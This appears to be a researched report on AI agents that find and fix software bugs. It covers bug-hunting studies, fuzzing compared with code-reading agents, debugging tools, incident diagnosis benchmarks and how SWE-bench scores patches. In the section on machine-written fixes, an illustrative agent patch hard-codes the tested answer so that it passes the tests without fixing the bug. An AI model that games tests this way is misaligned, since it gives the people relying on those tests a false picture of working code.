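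The agent wrote 984 bug reports across 933 modules. The researchers had the model score them, dropped the lowest-scoring fifth and drew 50 of the rest at random. Two researchers judged each report independently and then settled their disagreements. They concluded that 56% described real bugs and 32% described bugs worth reporting to the developers. With a sample of only 50, the true share of real bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. Of the 21 reports that scored full marks under a revised scheme, 18 described real bugs.

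The computing cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report. The researchers divided this by 56%, the share of reports that were real bugs, to get $9.93 per real bug. This assumes that the discarded fifth of the reports contained real bugs at the same rate as the rest. If it contained none, the figure would be about $12, which is still cheap. These figures leave out the cost of having people check the reports. In a later round, the team paid three experts to examine the most serious ones, which took an average of an hour per bug.

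The two researchers often disagreed at first about whether something was a bug, though both were experienced with software and had the report, the code and the documentation. Their agreement scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent reasoned that Easter must fall on a Sunday and found years in which the function's answer did not. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can give dates in the older Julian calendar, so the agent's rule did not hold for it.

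Newer systems probably raise fewer false alarms. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of the roughly 23,000 possible vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found in open-source software and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%), according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The security company Echo cautioned that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample, so the rate may apply only to the best candidates.

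### Fuzzing against reading code

The success of agents that read code raises the question of whether anyone still needs fuzzers. Google uses both on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's security research team Project Zero, compares them. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, runs continuously on many machines and usually picks up new code within hours. Big Sleep, an agent, runs once a day, reviewing newly added code and writing a test case for each bug it finds. Both send their results through ClusterFuzz, which sorts crashes and files reports.

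From April to September 2026, Big Sleep produced 441 reports and Fuzzilli 316. But many of Big Sleep's early reports were about settings and how parts of V8 fitted together, and had little effect on security. When Groß counted only reports classed as vulnerabilities, Big Sleep had 95 and Fuzzilli 178.

That count was misleading too, because it included duplicates and reports that needed no action. ClusterFuzz recognises duplicates partly by their crash traces, which can differ slightly for the same bug. In May, it filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it the same day without any engineer having worked on it, most likely because a fix for another report of the same bug had already resolved it. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities that had led to at least one fix and that nobody had marked as duplicates or intended behaviour. This left 45 for Big Sleep and 37 for Fuzzilli, roughly one in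 ten of each tool's original reports.

The two tools also found different bugs. Matching their reports gave an overlap of 25%, but Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate it. One likely reason is that once engineers fix a bug found by one tool, the other can no longer find it. Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, which put the overlap at about 60%. Even then, a large share of the bugs could be found by only one tool, and Groß recommends using both. He could not say which is cheaper per bug, because Google has not tuned either system for cost.

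V8 is well suited to fuzzing because Fuzzilli was designed for JavaScript engines and many of V8's bugs cause crashes. Anthropic's December 2026 experiment applied the same kinds of methods to bugs that don't cause crashes.

### Known logic bugs, with and without the rule

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes a test on 21 logic bugs that developers had disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from image-png, which reads and writes images, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The model received the source code from before each bug was fixed. It had three runs per bug with each method and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if one of the inputs produced different results in the old and fixed versions.

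The repaired version thus gave the researchers an oracle that the model did not have. The grading rule also leaves some room for luck. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the broken rule, but a thousand random guesses would almost certainly expose the page-count bug.

They tried four methods with the model Claude Mythos 5. In code review, an agent read the code and tested for the bugs it suspected. In informal proofs, the model tried to argue that the code was correct. A proof of the page-count function, for instance, would fail when the remainder is 0, because the items then fill q pages and the function returns q + 1. These proofs are written for a reader, unlike the machine-checked proofs covered in a later section. In the other two methods, the model worked with a fuzzer or a symbolic execution engine. They ran each method once with the broken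 invariant withheld, so that the model had to infer it, and once with the invariant supplied.

| Method | Bugs found, invariant withheld | Bugs found, invariant supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution driven by a model | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

With the rule, the model almost always found an input that broke it. Without the rule, its best method missed ten of the 21 bugs. The more elaborate tools added little. In the symbolic execution trial, the model found the 13 bugs by reading the code, and the engine could confirm only two of them. Fuzzing did badly even with the rule, possibly because random inputs rarely reached the state where these rules fail.

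Luo and colleagues' agent, by contrast, gained a great deal from a fuzzer. But they were looking for security vulnerabilities, many of which end in a memory error, and their agent wrote its rules at particular points inside the program, which gave the fuzzer closer targets. Anthropic's result is therefore best read as a finding about logic bugs in four well-tested projects.

The researchers also had nine models review the code without giving them the invariant. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest of these, found 15. Because the bugs were public, a model might have read about them during training, so the researchers asked each model about all 21 without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 remembered none. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to remember three, but it claimed to remember invented bugs about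 as often. Claude Opus 5 and later models each recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards.

Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Mythos 5.2 also found ten of the twelve that at least one model had recognised. Memory may therefore have inflated its total, although the older bugs may have been easier. The improvement over the year is still large on the nine unrecognised bugs, but that is a small sample.

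The agents also found bugs that the researchers weren't looking for. Another language model judged that the benchmark runs had turned up 316 other bugs in the same old versions, of which 189 were already fixed or known. In current software, code review revealed a flaw in the firmware update process of Caliptra, a security component for chips. Informal proofs revealed more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs can safely run inside the system's core.

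### Knowing what to look for

Anthropic's researchers named "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a continuing challenge. Their experiment may understate the difficulty, because they supplied the very invariant that the code broke. They knew which one to supply because somebody had already found the bug. A real program has hundreds of invariants and satisfies nearly all of them. Most projects have no list of their invariants, and a tester who had one would still have to work through it.

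People can narrow the search by describing the kind of bug they are worried about. On 30 November 2026 Amazon's cloud company, AWS, announced Project C2, a bug-finding service that uses automated reasoning, meaning mathematical logic and proof. A developer gives it a link to the code and a sentence or two about the kind of bug to look for, according to CNA's *Amazon's AWS unveils new software bugfinder at annual conference*. AWS says the service has found around 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, including some that language models miss, but CNA's report includes no comparison to support the claim about language models and no rate of false alarms. Access is still limited. The developer's description is a small hypothesis, and Anthropic's evidence suggests it could help a great deal.

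Without such guidance, different models look for different things. In November 2026 Echo published a test in which three models examined the same three software packages. They reported 121 possible flaws, 100 of which came from a single model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. Each model ran only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance, and many of the 121 may not be real flaws. The models also disagreed about what counts as a flaw. One rated a behaviour critical, another rated it high, and the third did not count it as a bug because it was documented.

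Much of the evidence about what code should do is in its names and surroundings. Maaz and colleagues found that models are particularly good at using this evidence, including a function's name, its documentation and the places that call it. Without it, the shop's function is just a formula, a // b + 1. That formula is wrong for counting pages but right for counting the posts in a fence with one post at the start and another every b metres. For example, a 30-metre fence with posts every 10 metres needs four.

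## How a failure is traced to its cause

An engineer who knows that the page count is wrong for 30 items may not know why. To find out, the engineer reproduces the failure, cuts the input down to little more than what triggers it, guesses at the cause, looks at what the program is doing internally, and tests the guess with an experiment. If the guess is wrong, the engineer tries again, usually with better evidence.

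For the page-count function, the debugging loop takes a few minutes. The function returns the wrong answer for 30 items on every call, and it also fails for smaller numbers, down to pages(1, 1), which returns 2 pages for a single item. The size of the shop therefore doesn't explain the failure, and 31 items at 10 to a page correctly give 4. A better guess is that the function fails when the last page is exactly full. If so, it should give a wrong answer for 40 items and right answers for 39 and 41, and it does. If an engineer pauses the program halfway through the formula, 30 // 10 is already 3, so the extra page must come from the "+ 1".

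The loop ends when the engineer confirms the guess, a step that is easy to skip. The failure is correlated with full last pages, but correlation doesn't prove causation. The engineer therefore changes only the suspected cause, for instance by adding the extra page only when there is a remainder, and checks that the failure disappears. Restoring the old line should bring the failure back.

### Shrinking the input

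Real inputs are usually larger than two small numbers. Delta debugging, which Zeller first used to find the harmful change among thousands, also works on the parts of an input. Suppose the shop's product list crashes when it holds a particular set of eight products. Nobody knows yet that the crash happens because products 3 and 6 share a product code. Cutting the list in half and keeping the half that crashes doesn't work, because product 3 is in one half and product 6 is in the other, so neither half crashes.

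Delta debugging handles this by also testing what remains when a piece is taken away:

1. Cut the list into n pieces, starting with n = 2.
2. Test each piece alone. If one crashes, keep only that piece and return to step 1 with n = 2.
3. If none does, test the list with each piece removed in turn. If a shortened list still crashes, keep it, lower n by one (but not below 2) and return to step 1.
4. If nothing crashed, double n, up to one product per piece, and return to step 1. If every piece was already a single product, stop.

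| List | Pieces | Each piece alone | List with one piece removed | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 2 | 1–4 and 5–8 pass | The same two lists | Cut into 4 |
| 1–8 | 4 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 pass | Without 1–2: crash | Keep 3–8 |
| 3–8 | 3 | All pass | Without 3–4: pass; without 5–6: pass; without 7–8: crash | Keep 3–6 |
| 3–6 | 2 | Both pass | The same two lists | Cut into 4 |
| 3–6 | 4 | 3, 4, 5 and 6 pass | Without 3: pass; without 4: crash | Keep 3, 5, 6 |
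| 3, 5, 6 | 3 | All pass | Without 3: pass; without 5: crash | Keep 3, 6 |
| 3, 6 | 2 | Both pass | The same two lists | Stop |

Several of these lists come up more than once, so a program that stores earlier results needs only 16 runs. Trying every selection from eight products would take 255 runs.

Removing any one product from the final list makes the crash go away, but a different, shorter list may also cause it. For example, if products 1 and 2 together caused a crash and product 8 alone also did, the search would try the first half first and stop at 1 and 2. The final list also doesn't explain the crash, since products 3 and 6 may look unrelated until somebody compares their codes.

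### Agents with a debugger

Engineers use a debugger to pause a running program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and print the values of its variables. Early AI coding tools mostly worked without one. According to Microsoft's *Debug-gym*, they proposed a fix from the code and the error message, and did not seek more information when the fix failed. To change this, the paper introduced an environment in which agents could list and view files, rewrite code, run it, and control pdb, the standard Python debugger.

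The technical report *debug-gym* (2025) tested a simple agent with nine language models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Each task is a real issue report from a Python project, together with the code as it stood at the time, and the agent succeeds if its patch passes tests that it cannot see. Access to a debugger helped the better models considerably, but the agent rarely solved more than half of the tasks. The report concluded that agents were "still far from being proficient debuggers" and attributed this to their training data, which contains few records of people debugging step by step.

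Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, attribute more of the problem to the debugger. A person can step through a program line by line with almost no effort, but an agent has to run the whole language model again at every step to learn the value of one variable.

One example is a bug in astropy, an astronomy library. One of its functions works out which outputs of a mathematical model depend on which inputs. When one model was nested inside another, the function gave a wrong answer without crashing. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 reproduced the wrong answer, edited the code without knowing the cause, and got the same wrong answer again. With the pdb debugger, it spent 29 exchanges stepping through the code and then gave up on the tool.

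The researchers' alternative records a whole function call, including its inputs, every line that ran and what that line changed, the returned value, and the calls to and from other functions. In the astropy case, such a record shows a helper function receiving correct values and returning a corrupted table. The agent can then set a breakpoint in that function for exactly this case and find the faulty line, which fills part of the table with ones instead of copying the values the function received.

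A basic agent with this interface solved 63.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, at an average cost of $1.28 per task. Adding the interface to two existing agents raised the number of tasks they solved by 6.2% to 18.5%. Microsoft's experiment used a different set of tasks, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable, but the same model did better when it had a clearer view of the program.

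### Comparing runs that pass with runs that fail

Even with a good debugger, an agent must decide where to look. An older family of tools helps by ranking lines according to how strongly running them correlates with failure. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the weakness of such rankings with a function that should return the middle one of three numbers. The ranking correctly puts line 6, which returns y, at the top, but a passing test also runs that line. In the failing run y is smaller than x at line 6, while in the passing run the two are equal, and the ranking doesn't show this difference.

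The tool FORECAST compares failing tests with passing tests that share code with them. It runs both and records which conditions held, how variables compared, where each value came from and which functions ran. For every function that both kinds of run reach, it picks the observation that best distinguishes failing runs from passing ones, sometimes joining two with "and" or "or". It lists the strongest of these in the order they occurred and adds the list, called a cause chain, to the bug report.

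The score for each observation depends on four counts. Let a be the number of failing cases where it holds, b the passing cases where it holds, c the failing cases where it doesn't, and d the passing cases where it doesn't. The score is

(a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c)),

which is 1 for a perfect separation and 0 for no relation. Take the original page-count function at 10 items to a page, with 25 and 31 items as passing cases and 30 and 40 as failing ones. For "the remainder is 0", a and d are 2 and b and c are 0, so the score is 4/4, or 1. For "there are at least 30 items", the 31-item case spoils the pattern and the score is 2/√12, about 0.58. FORECAST normally drops anything below 0.6. It would probably miss the winning observation too, because the function never computes a remainder and the tool records only what a program does.

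The team tested five repair agents on SWE-bench Lite with and without the chains. Running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents solved 48.5% of the tasks without the chains and 70.9% with them. On the freely downloadable model Qwen3.5, the chains lifted the share from 31.2% to 56.1%. Every agent improved with both models. Qwen3.5 with a diagnosis solved more tasks than Claude Haiku 4.5 without one.

Several controls suggest that the content of the chains was responsible for the gain. Agents given the chain for a different bug in the same project did about as well as agents given none. When agents received only the locations, without the conditions and values, most of the gain disappeared. One agent given the failing tests and their output instead of a chain got 40% of the gain. Only 55% of the chains named a file that the developers had changed in their own fix, but the others helped too. With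 Haiku, the gain was 23.7 percentage points when the chain named such a file and 20.7 when it didn't.

The experiment starts with a large advantage because developers wrote the failing tests to go with the fix. An engineer with a new bug report has no such test, and the researchers leave writing one to other tools. Another limitation is that FORECAST shows only that an observation correlates with the failure. It never changes the program's state to test whether the failure depends on what was observed, so the agent still has to do that.

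### Reasoning without running anything

Sometimes an agent cannot run the code, perhaps because the project needs software that isn't installed. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested whether a stricter form of argument would help agents that could read a project's files but not run its code. Half the time, the agents had to fill in a template that required them to state the premises, trace what each test would do with references to the code, and only then draw a conclusion.

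In one test, the agent had to predict whether two patches would give the same test results. Both patches for Django, a web framework, were meant to print the last two digits of a year before 1000. One of them called `format`, which normally turns a number into text, and an agent reasoning without the template concluded that the patches were equivalent. An agent with the template looked up `format` and found that this file defined its own `format` function, which expects a date and fails when given a number. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs of patches, the template raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%, but required 2.8 times as many steps.

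The results for finding faults were less impressive. The agent was given a failing test from a Java project, without any error message, and could make five guesses at the faulty lines. On 90 bugs, Opus 4.5 covered every faulty region in 43.3% of cases when reasoning freely and 47.8% with the template, a difference of four bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with the template. Many of the failures involved bugs some distance from the test. For example, one test called a function that reads spreadsheet-like files, but the fault was in a separate class that holds the settings, and the model consistently overlooked it.

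A detailed argument can also make a wrong conclusion more convincing. When asked about a Python program, an agent carefully traced five functions and reported an unhandled special case, but missed that later code already handled it.

### Code that is nearly correct

In all these experiments, the agent is told that something is broken, but an agent checking its own work gets no such hint. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether models could judge a nearly correct program, separately from whether they could write one. It used 173 faulty solutions to 76 programming puzzles. Language models had written the solutions, and each passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. A model had to judge whether a solution was correct, then produce an input that exposed the fault along with the right output, and then repair the program.

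The page-count function has a fault of this type. A model asked to expose it could propose a test with 31 items and an expected answer of 4. That test is valid, but the faulty function passes it, so the model has to choose 30 items instead.

When told that there was a bug, 12 models wrote valid test inputs 86.4% of the time on average, but only 61.3% of their tests exposed the bug. Without that hint, they judged the code correctly 71.4% of the time and produced a test that exposed the bug in 49.9% of cases. They had difficulty guessing what might be wrong, but usually worked out the right output once they had an input that revealed the bug.

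Skill at writing code was a poor predictor of this ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.1% of the puzzles from scratch, the best result of the 12, but exposed only 48.0% of the bugs without a hint. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 57.9% of the puzzles but exposed 69.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6 exposed the most bugs, at 75.1%. All three models now have stronger successors, so these scores are out of date, but the mismatch between the two skills may persist.

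In a Salesforce study, models' average success rate on the first attempt fell from 58.6% to 51.8% when they had to write a test before repairing the code. *VIBEPASS* attributes this to bad tests, which lead models to patch in the wrong direction. When the tests did expose the fault, strong models did better with their own tests than with ones supplied to them. A diagnosis therefore helps only if it is right, and a model that can't tell whether its diagnosis is right may do better without one.

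### What helps in a bug report

Common advice for reporting a bug is to describe what you did, what happened and what you expected. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) checked whether this advice suits AI agents. They labelled each sentence of the 441 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified by its content, and ran an agent on each report three times with each of three models.

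A suggested fix in the bug report helped the agent most. A suggestion in plain words multiplied the odds of success by 3.16, and one written as code by 3.97. These would raise an even chance of fixing a bug to roughly 76% and 80%. Reports that named the faulty place in the code or gave steps for reproducing the bug also did better, but these effects were too uncertain to rule out chance. Long reports and those that referred to outside discussions did worse.

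Reports with suggested fixes might concern easier bugs, so the researchers took 65 reports that contained every kind of information and removed one kind at a time. Agents did about as well without the reproduction steps and the expected behaviour. Removing the suggested fix lowered their odds of success by a third, and removing both the fix and the location lowered them by more than half.

In the shop, "page four is empty when I have 30 products" is a good complaint from a customer. "The page count adds one even when the division is exact" would help an agent more, but its writer has already diagnosed the bug. About a fifth of the reports suggested a fix in words, and fewer than a tenth included one as code. Some of an agent's success on such benchmarks is therefore due to the person who wrote the report.

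### From one program to many

The failures so far each happened inside one program that an agent can run again. A large shop has separate programs, called services, for things such as the catalogue, stock and payments, which run on many machines and send each other messages. Suppose two customers buy the last mug at the same moment. Two servers both read that one mug is in stock, confirm the sale and record that none is left. Each server's code looks fine by itself, and the fault appears only if the second server reads the stock before the first has updated it.

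The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of servers. Two servers that each take ten steps can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and three servers in more than five trillion. An engineer usually can't choose which of these orders occurs, so the failure may not recur when the engineer tries to reproduce it.

Intermittent failures undermine the tools described above, which need a test that gives the same result every time. If a crash occurs in only one run out of ten, it takes 44 runs without a crash to be 99% sure that a list of products is harmless, so the 16 runs in the delta debugging example could become about 700.

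Engineers therefore rely on records made while the system was running. Logs are lines of text that programs write about what they are doing, metrics are measurements such as memory use taken at regular intervals, and traces follow a single request from service to service. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such evidence helps an agent, using 60 bugs that developers had fixed in 13 open-source systems of this kind, such as databases that keep copies of their data on several machines. Agents had to repair each bug twice, once with only the code and a description of the symptom, and once with a short bundle of added evidence, such as logs, error output and notes on suspicious code.

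On the 31 hardest bugs, ten models solved an average of 31% without the bundle of extra evidence and 50% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 did best without it, at 51.6%, and GPT-5.4 did best with it, at 67.7%. Six of the models had published scores of 73.8% to 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, but without the bundle they solved between 9.7% and 51.6% of these bugs. Being good at repairing a single program evidently does not guarantee being good at solving bugs like these.

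The evidence helped most with timing faults, like the one with the mug, where success rose from 30% to 75%, although there were only four such bugs in this group. It helped least when several machines had to agree on a sequence of steps, for example when choosing which of them is in charge, and success there rose from 27.7% to 39.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the ten models, had prepared all the bundles, and some of its notes concerned the part of the code that contained the fault, so part of the diagnosis was already done.

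Accurate evidence could also mislead. A test of the Kvrocks database failed because the main server's disk use grew past 512 megabytes. Opus 4.6 found that one of the database's storage limits was also 512 megabytes, and spent 45 of its 205 steps reading the storage code. The real fault was in the part that sends data to the other servers. That part had got stuck waiting for a connection. Yan and colleagues found that the extra evidence tended to mislead when many steps of cause and effect separated it from the fault.

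### Incidents in running services

When a live service breaks, the first job is often to find out which part is responsible. The cause may be a wrong setting or a failing disk rather than a bug. Engineers call this work site reliability engineering. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), OpenRCA, a benchmark for the diagnostic part, contains 335 failures and 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces, and the best model solved about 11% of the cases when the benchmark first appeared.

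Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the OpenRCA benchmark in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* For each failure, the system receives the correct half-hour of records, about 2 gigabytes, which is far more than a model can read at once. Depending on the question, it must name the responsible component, the type of fault, the time the fault began (to within a minute), or a combination of these. OpenRCA's own agent, running on GPT-5.2, gave fully correct answers in 11% to 29% of cases, depending on the part of the benchmark.

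In 69 of the 70 cases the researchers examined, the faulty component had abnormal readings, and in 65 these began within a minute of the true start of the failure. But many healthy components also had abnormal readings. The benchmark's agent often skipped some of the files and tended to settle on the first abnormality it found.

Gopal and Krishnan built their own system, which extracted the abnormal readings in advance, and then varied the guidance it received. In one experiment, a model studied failures from one installation, along with the correct answers, and wrote rules for telling kinds of fault apart. On a second installation of the same system, these rules raised the share of fully correct answers from 14.1% to 35.9%. Rules that a model wrote without seeing any failures, using just the names of the faults and measurements, raised it to 19.2%.

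They also found that a sensible-sounding instruction could do harm. It told the model to prefer the abnormality that began earliest, since causes come before effects. On the second installation, deleting just this instruction raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 19 out of 78 and reduced the typical error in the starting time from 700 seconds to 34. The likely explanation is that the earliest abnormal readings in a half-hour were often left over from the previous fault. With so few cases, chance could account for some of the improvement in solved cases, but the example illustrates the kind of knowledge experienced staff have of their own system and a newcomer lacks.

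An agent also cannot try anything out on recorded data. Researchers have therefore built live test systems, in which they deliberately cause a failure and let the agent investigate and act. One early example, AIOpsLab, breaks each incident into separate exercises, such as noticing the problem and locating it. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, object to this separation because earlier steps shape later ones in a real incident. They also say that AIOpsLab and a similar benchmark, ITBench, mostly place a single fault in an otherwise quiet system. Their own 90 problems add harmless disturbances, simultaneous faults, and faults in the hardware or operating system.

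In one problem, the services in a hotel booking system wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply before trying again, up to 30 times. The system handles 3,000 requests a second until a brief burst of other work slows the machines. Replies then come too late, so every service repeats its requests, and the repeats keep the machines too busy to reply in time even after the burst ends. An agent that looks only at the current state of the system will find overloaded machines but no sign of what overloaded them. The lasting cause is the combination of the short wait and the many retries, which had done no harm before the burst.

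The rate of correct diagnoses ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% across the combinations of agent and model that Clark and colleagues tried. Agents were good at diagnosing faults in the application itself and much worse at diagnosing those in other layers. When two things had failed at once, agents tended to find one and stop. Results were similar on *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark launched the same month by IBM and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The leading models scored below 50% on diagnosing incidents in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services on many machines.

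### When the record is thin

Reading more does not help when nobody recorded the decisive fact. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests models on written incident reports, which are often sparse. In one case, users could not upload files. A model correctly named file upload as the affected part but blamed a general problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The actual cause was a changed setting in the load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers.

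Answers like this can look better than they are. Descriptions of causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is what users noticed and B is the cause. The incident report usually contains A, so a model can repeat it, get B wrong and still earn a high score from software that compares its wording with that of the correct answer. A tired engineer might also mistake such an answer for a correct one.

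Companies already sell agents that trace failures to their causes. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) lists products from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Resolve AI, and Clark and colleagues report that SREGym played a part in the releases of two others, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0. The fact that a product is on sale doesn't show how often its diagnoses are right. An agent that succeeds in half of cases could still save time if it gathers the relevant logs and an engineer checks its conclusion, but it would be a poor choice for changing a payment system unsupervised.

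Incomplete logs are hardest to make up for when a failure is rare, as with the payment system that breaks down once a month. If its logs don't record which server acted first, even a perfect reader could only list possible causes. The sensible next step is to add a line of code that records the order of events, which an agent can write in seconds, and then wait for the next failure.

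## Whether machine-written fixes are correct

A correct fix removes the root cause of a failure, leaves the rest of the program's behaviour alone and introduces no new fault. A patch can pass every test without meeting this definition. Suppose the shop's engineer asks three agents to repair the page count and runs two tests on each result: the old one with 25 items, and a new one that expects 3 pages for 30 items, both at 10 to a page. The agents return these patches:

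- Patch A, `3 if n == 30 else n // size + 1`, returns 3 whenever there are 30 items and otherwise uses the old formula.
- Patch B, `(n + size - 1) // size`, is the rounded-up division that the engineer chose in the first section.
- Patch C, `max(1, (n + size - 1) // size)`, does the same but never returns fewer than one page.

All three pass both tests. Other inputs tell them apart:

| Items and page size | Pages needed | Original | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
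|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 items, 10 per page | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 items, 10 per page | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 40 items, 10 per page | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 30 items, 7 per page | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 items, 10 per page | The owner's choice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Patch A is overfitted. It hard-codes the answer to the test instead of counting pages, so 40 items still produce an empty fifth page. It also breaks a call that used to work, returning 3 for 30 items at 7 to a page, so the last nine products disappear from the shop. One more test with either of these inputs would catch the error.

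Patches B and C differ only for an empty shop, where the right answer depends on what the owner wants. The original function returned one page in that case, so C preserves its behaviour and B changes it. An engineer could easily approve either patch without noticing that this decides how an empty shop is handled.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Researchers mostly measure automated repair with SWE-bench, whose smaller versions came up in the previous section. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes the full set as 2,294 repair tasks taken from the issue reports and code changes of 12 widely used Python projects.

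After an agent submits its patch, the grader runs two groups of hidden tests. The first group failed before the developers made their own fix, and the patch must make these tests pass. The second group passed all along and must keep passing. In the shop example, the test with 30 items would belong to the first group and the test with 25 items to the second. If those were the only hidden tests, patch A would count as a solution.

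OpenAI released the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after people filtered out tasks that seemed too hard or impossible. This soon became the version that companies quoted. By mid-September 2025 its public leaderboard had 133 entries, with a median score of 46.6% and a best score of 76.8%, according to Martinez and Franch. In June 2026 the consultancy blog Digital Applied reported that Claude Fable 5 led another leaderboard with 95.0%, and that 99 of the 100 scores on that board were self-reported.

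### Why a high score came to mean less

By then, OpenAI had stopped reporting its own scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) argues that improvements increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw during training. The tasks come from public projects, and language models learn from public code. OpenAI found that models that had seen the problems were more likely to succeed, because they had information that the tests required but the task descriptions left out.

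Many of the tests also reject working solutions. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found this flaw in at least 59.4% of them. In the shop example, a hidden test might expect 0 pages for an empty list, even though the customer complained only about page four. Patch C would fail that test despite fixing the reported problem.

Those percentages mean that at least 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 tasks, so it must have passed the tests on at least 57 of the faulty ones. A good model might sometimes guess what the developers had in mind, but memorization is an obvious alternative explanation, and the two can't be distinguished from the score alone.

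Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects, and doubts whether the results carry over to private code that no model has seen.

### The benchmarks that followed

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI built from longer and more realistic tasks. Scale Labs, Scale's research site, reported that the two best models initially, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, solved about 23% of the tasks, while most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

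The best score on Pro depends on who ran the test. Scale runs every model inside identical software, and Muse Spark 1.1 led its ranking in November 2026 with 61.5%, according to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score that a company reported for its own model, at 89.9%. Some of this difference comes from the software around the model. Digital Applied found a gap of 17.3 points on Pro between a vendor's figure and Scale's.

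For another successor, DeepSWE, people wrote new problems and tests for real projects instead of taking finished changes from the projects' history, so there is no published answer to memorise. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 70% of these problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%. Its example problem is an extension to a programming language, so DeepSWE tests building features at least as much as fixing bugs.

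Senior SWE-Bench also grades the quality of the code. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported a basic score for working solutions and a "tasteful" score that also takes account of design. GPT-5.5 led on the basic score, with 56.8% against 46.5% for Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5 led on the tasteful score, with 29.1% against 15.9%. A company choosing between them by the basic score would have picked GPT-5.5, even though its working solutions were much less likely to be judged tasteful.

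The most relevant new benchmark for debugging is a set of 83 regressions from Python projects. For each regression, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, found the change that introduced the bug and the later change that fixed it, and confirmed that the same test failed after the first change and passed after the second. The best combination of agent and model repaired 68.7% of the regressions.

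The researchers also marked the root cause separately from the repair, because a repair can add a guard that stops a failure without fixing its cause elsewhere in the code. In one of their examples, from the monitoring program Checkmk, a rewrite changed the value that meant "no information about this network link" from a special marker to an empty list. A later check treated the empty list as information and reported the link as down. The developers restored the marker. A patch that made the later check ignore empty lists would probably pass the same test, but it would leave the misleading value in place for any other code that reads it.

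### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

The people who run an open-source project, its maintainers, consider more than test results when they decide whether to merge a proposed change (a pull request, or PR) into the main version. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much maintainers' decisions differ from test results. METR hired four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks.

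The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each patch. The patches included 47 that human developers had written and the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Some of the changes may have looked dated, and the reviewers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but the result also means that a maintainer's verdict is a noisy measure. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

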